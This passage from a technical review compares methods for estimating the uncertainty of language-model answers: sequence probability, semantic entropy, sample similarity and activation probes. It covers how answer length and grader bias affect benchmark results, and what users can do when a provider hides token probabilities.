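Vashurin and colleagues grouped their two models' answers by length, which shows at what length confidence computed from a single answer stops being competitive. Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The last column uses the average similarity between sampled answers, measured with a small model that classifies whether one text follows from another.

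| Answer length (characters) | Sequence probability | Average per token | Semantic entropy | Similarity of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

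Sequence probability performs best on answers of up to six characters and much worse than the other methods on answers longer than about 85. Averaging per token doesn't help with long answers, so the number of factors in the product can't be the main problem. A long answer can be worded in many more ways, which lowers the probability of each wording. The tasks also differ between length groups, with translations, summaries and worked maths solutions among the longest answers, so length may not explain the whole decline.

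The grading may exaggerate the last column's lead. Vashurin and colleagues graded most answers with AlignScore, a model trained partly on the same kind of task as the model that judges similarity. On translations, the similarity scores won clearly under AlignScore, but no method won clearly under COMET, a metric designed for translation. Still, a similarity score based only on shared words reached 0.57 on the longest answers, more than twice the 0.26 for sequence probability. Sampling seems to help with long texts, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

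A long text can also contain both true and false claims, so a single score for the whole text may not be very useful. Vashurin and colleagues scored individual claims in biographies that Mistral 7B wrote. The probability of a claim's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.65, and claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.74. The latter method replaces single words with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes, which addresses the paraphrase problem without sampling more answers.

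### When the grader also prefers short answers

An image classifier's prediction can be checked directly against the label, but a free-text answer has to be graded. Many papers automate the grading by counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets an F1 score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is equally correct, but only one of its six words matches, so its F1 is 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, the grader marks it wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for the longer answer, so the benchmark counts the low score as a detected error even though the answer is correct.

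Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors can change which method wins if they share a bias with one of the uncertainty scores, such as when both depend on answer length. A grader whose errors are unrelated to the scores only adds noise. If 90% of the answers such a grader marks right are right, and 90% of those it marks wrong are wrong, the paper's formula turns true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 into measured ones of 0.74 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

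They checked this with eight uncertainty methods, seven graders, four question-answering datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Answer length was a competitive uncertainty score under graders that compare words or text embeddings, but it came last under language-model graders. The language-model graders agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers.

This bias might account for some of the single answer's lead in Aichberger and colleagues' results. On short phrases, the lead falls from about 0.02 with word-overlap grading to about 0.01 with a language model as the grader. But short phrases vary little in length, and the grader, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the models tested. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to answer and to grade could inflate an uncertainty score.

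### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer will be right. It plays the same role as the learned confidence scores for image classifiers, and training it requires answers marked as right or wrong.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained a probe on activations from the prompt alone. These are the probe's AUROCs on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

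| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The probe catches some errors that semantic entropy misses. Qwen often gave the same answer in every sample, which makes semantic entropy zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The probe gave many of the wrong answers in this group a higher risk. Phillips and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which improved error detection on average on all three question sets.

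The blind spot matters most when the error target is strict. When Ministral answered biomedical questions, neither semantic entropy nor the average log-probability could bring the error rate on accepted answers down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the achievable error rate. But on the hardest set of medical questions, combining the probe with semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its error targets.

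Probes can also do worse than sequence probability. In *From Signals to Transfer*, one probe on Llama 3.1 8B's embeddings had an AUROC of 0.661 on biographical questions and 0.562 on the unfamiliar sets, about 0.09 below sequence probability in both cases. Sequence probability involves no training, but its AUROC also dropped by 0.108 on the unfamiliar sets, so the probe's drop is not clear evidence that its training failed to transfer.

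Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently, and none of these comparisons covers a leading model of 2026.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some companies that sell access to language models return token probabilities with the text, and others return only the text. Users need token probabilities to compute sequence probability, and access to the model's activations to use a probe.

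The user can still sample several answers and compare them. If seven of ten answers share one meaning, two share a second and one has a third, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80. The largest group's share, 0.7, roughly estimates the model's probability for that meaning. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

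Asking the model how confident it is takes much less computation than comparing sampled answers. Vashurin and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4o-mini and on instruction-trained versions of Mistral and Stable LM, using only the text of the answers. Comparing samples worked better on trivia questions and on questions about a conversation. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the models' stated confidence worked better, most consistently with GPT-4o-mini. Users can therefore choose a method by task, ideally after testing both on questions with known answers.

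Another option is to run the hidden model's answer through an open model and use the open model's token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues advise against judging uncertainty methods this way, because the open model might have written something quite different. A low probability may mean only that the two models phrase things differently.
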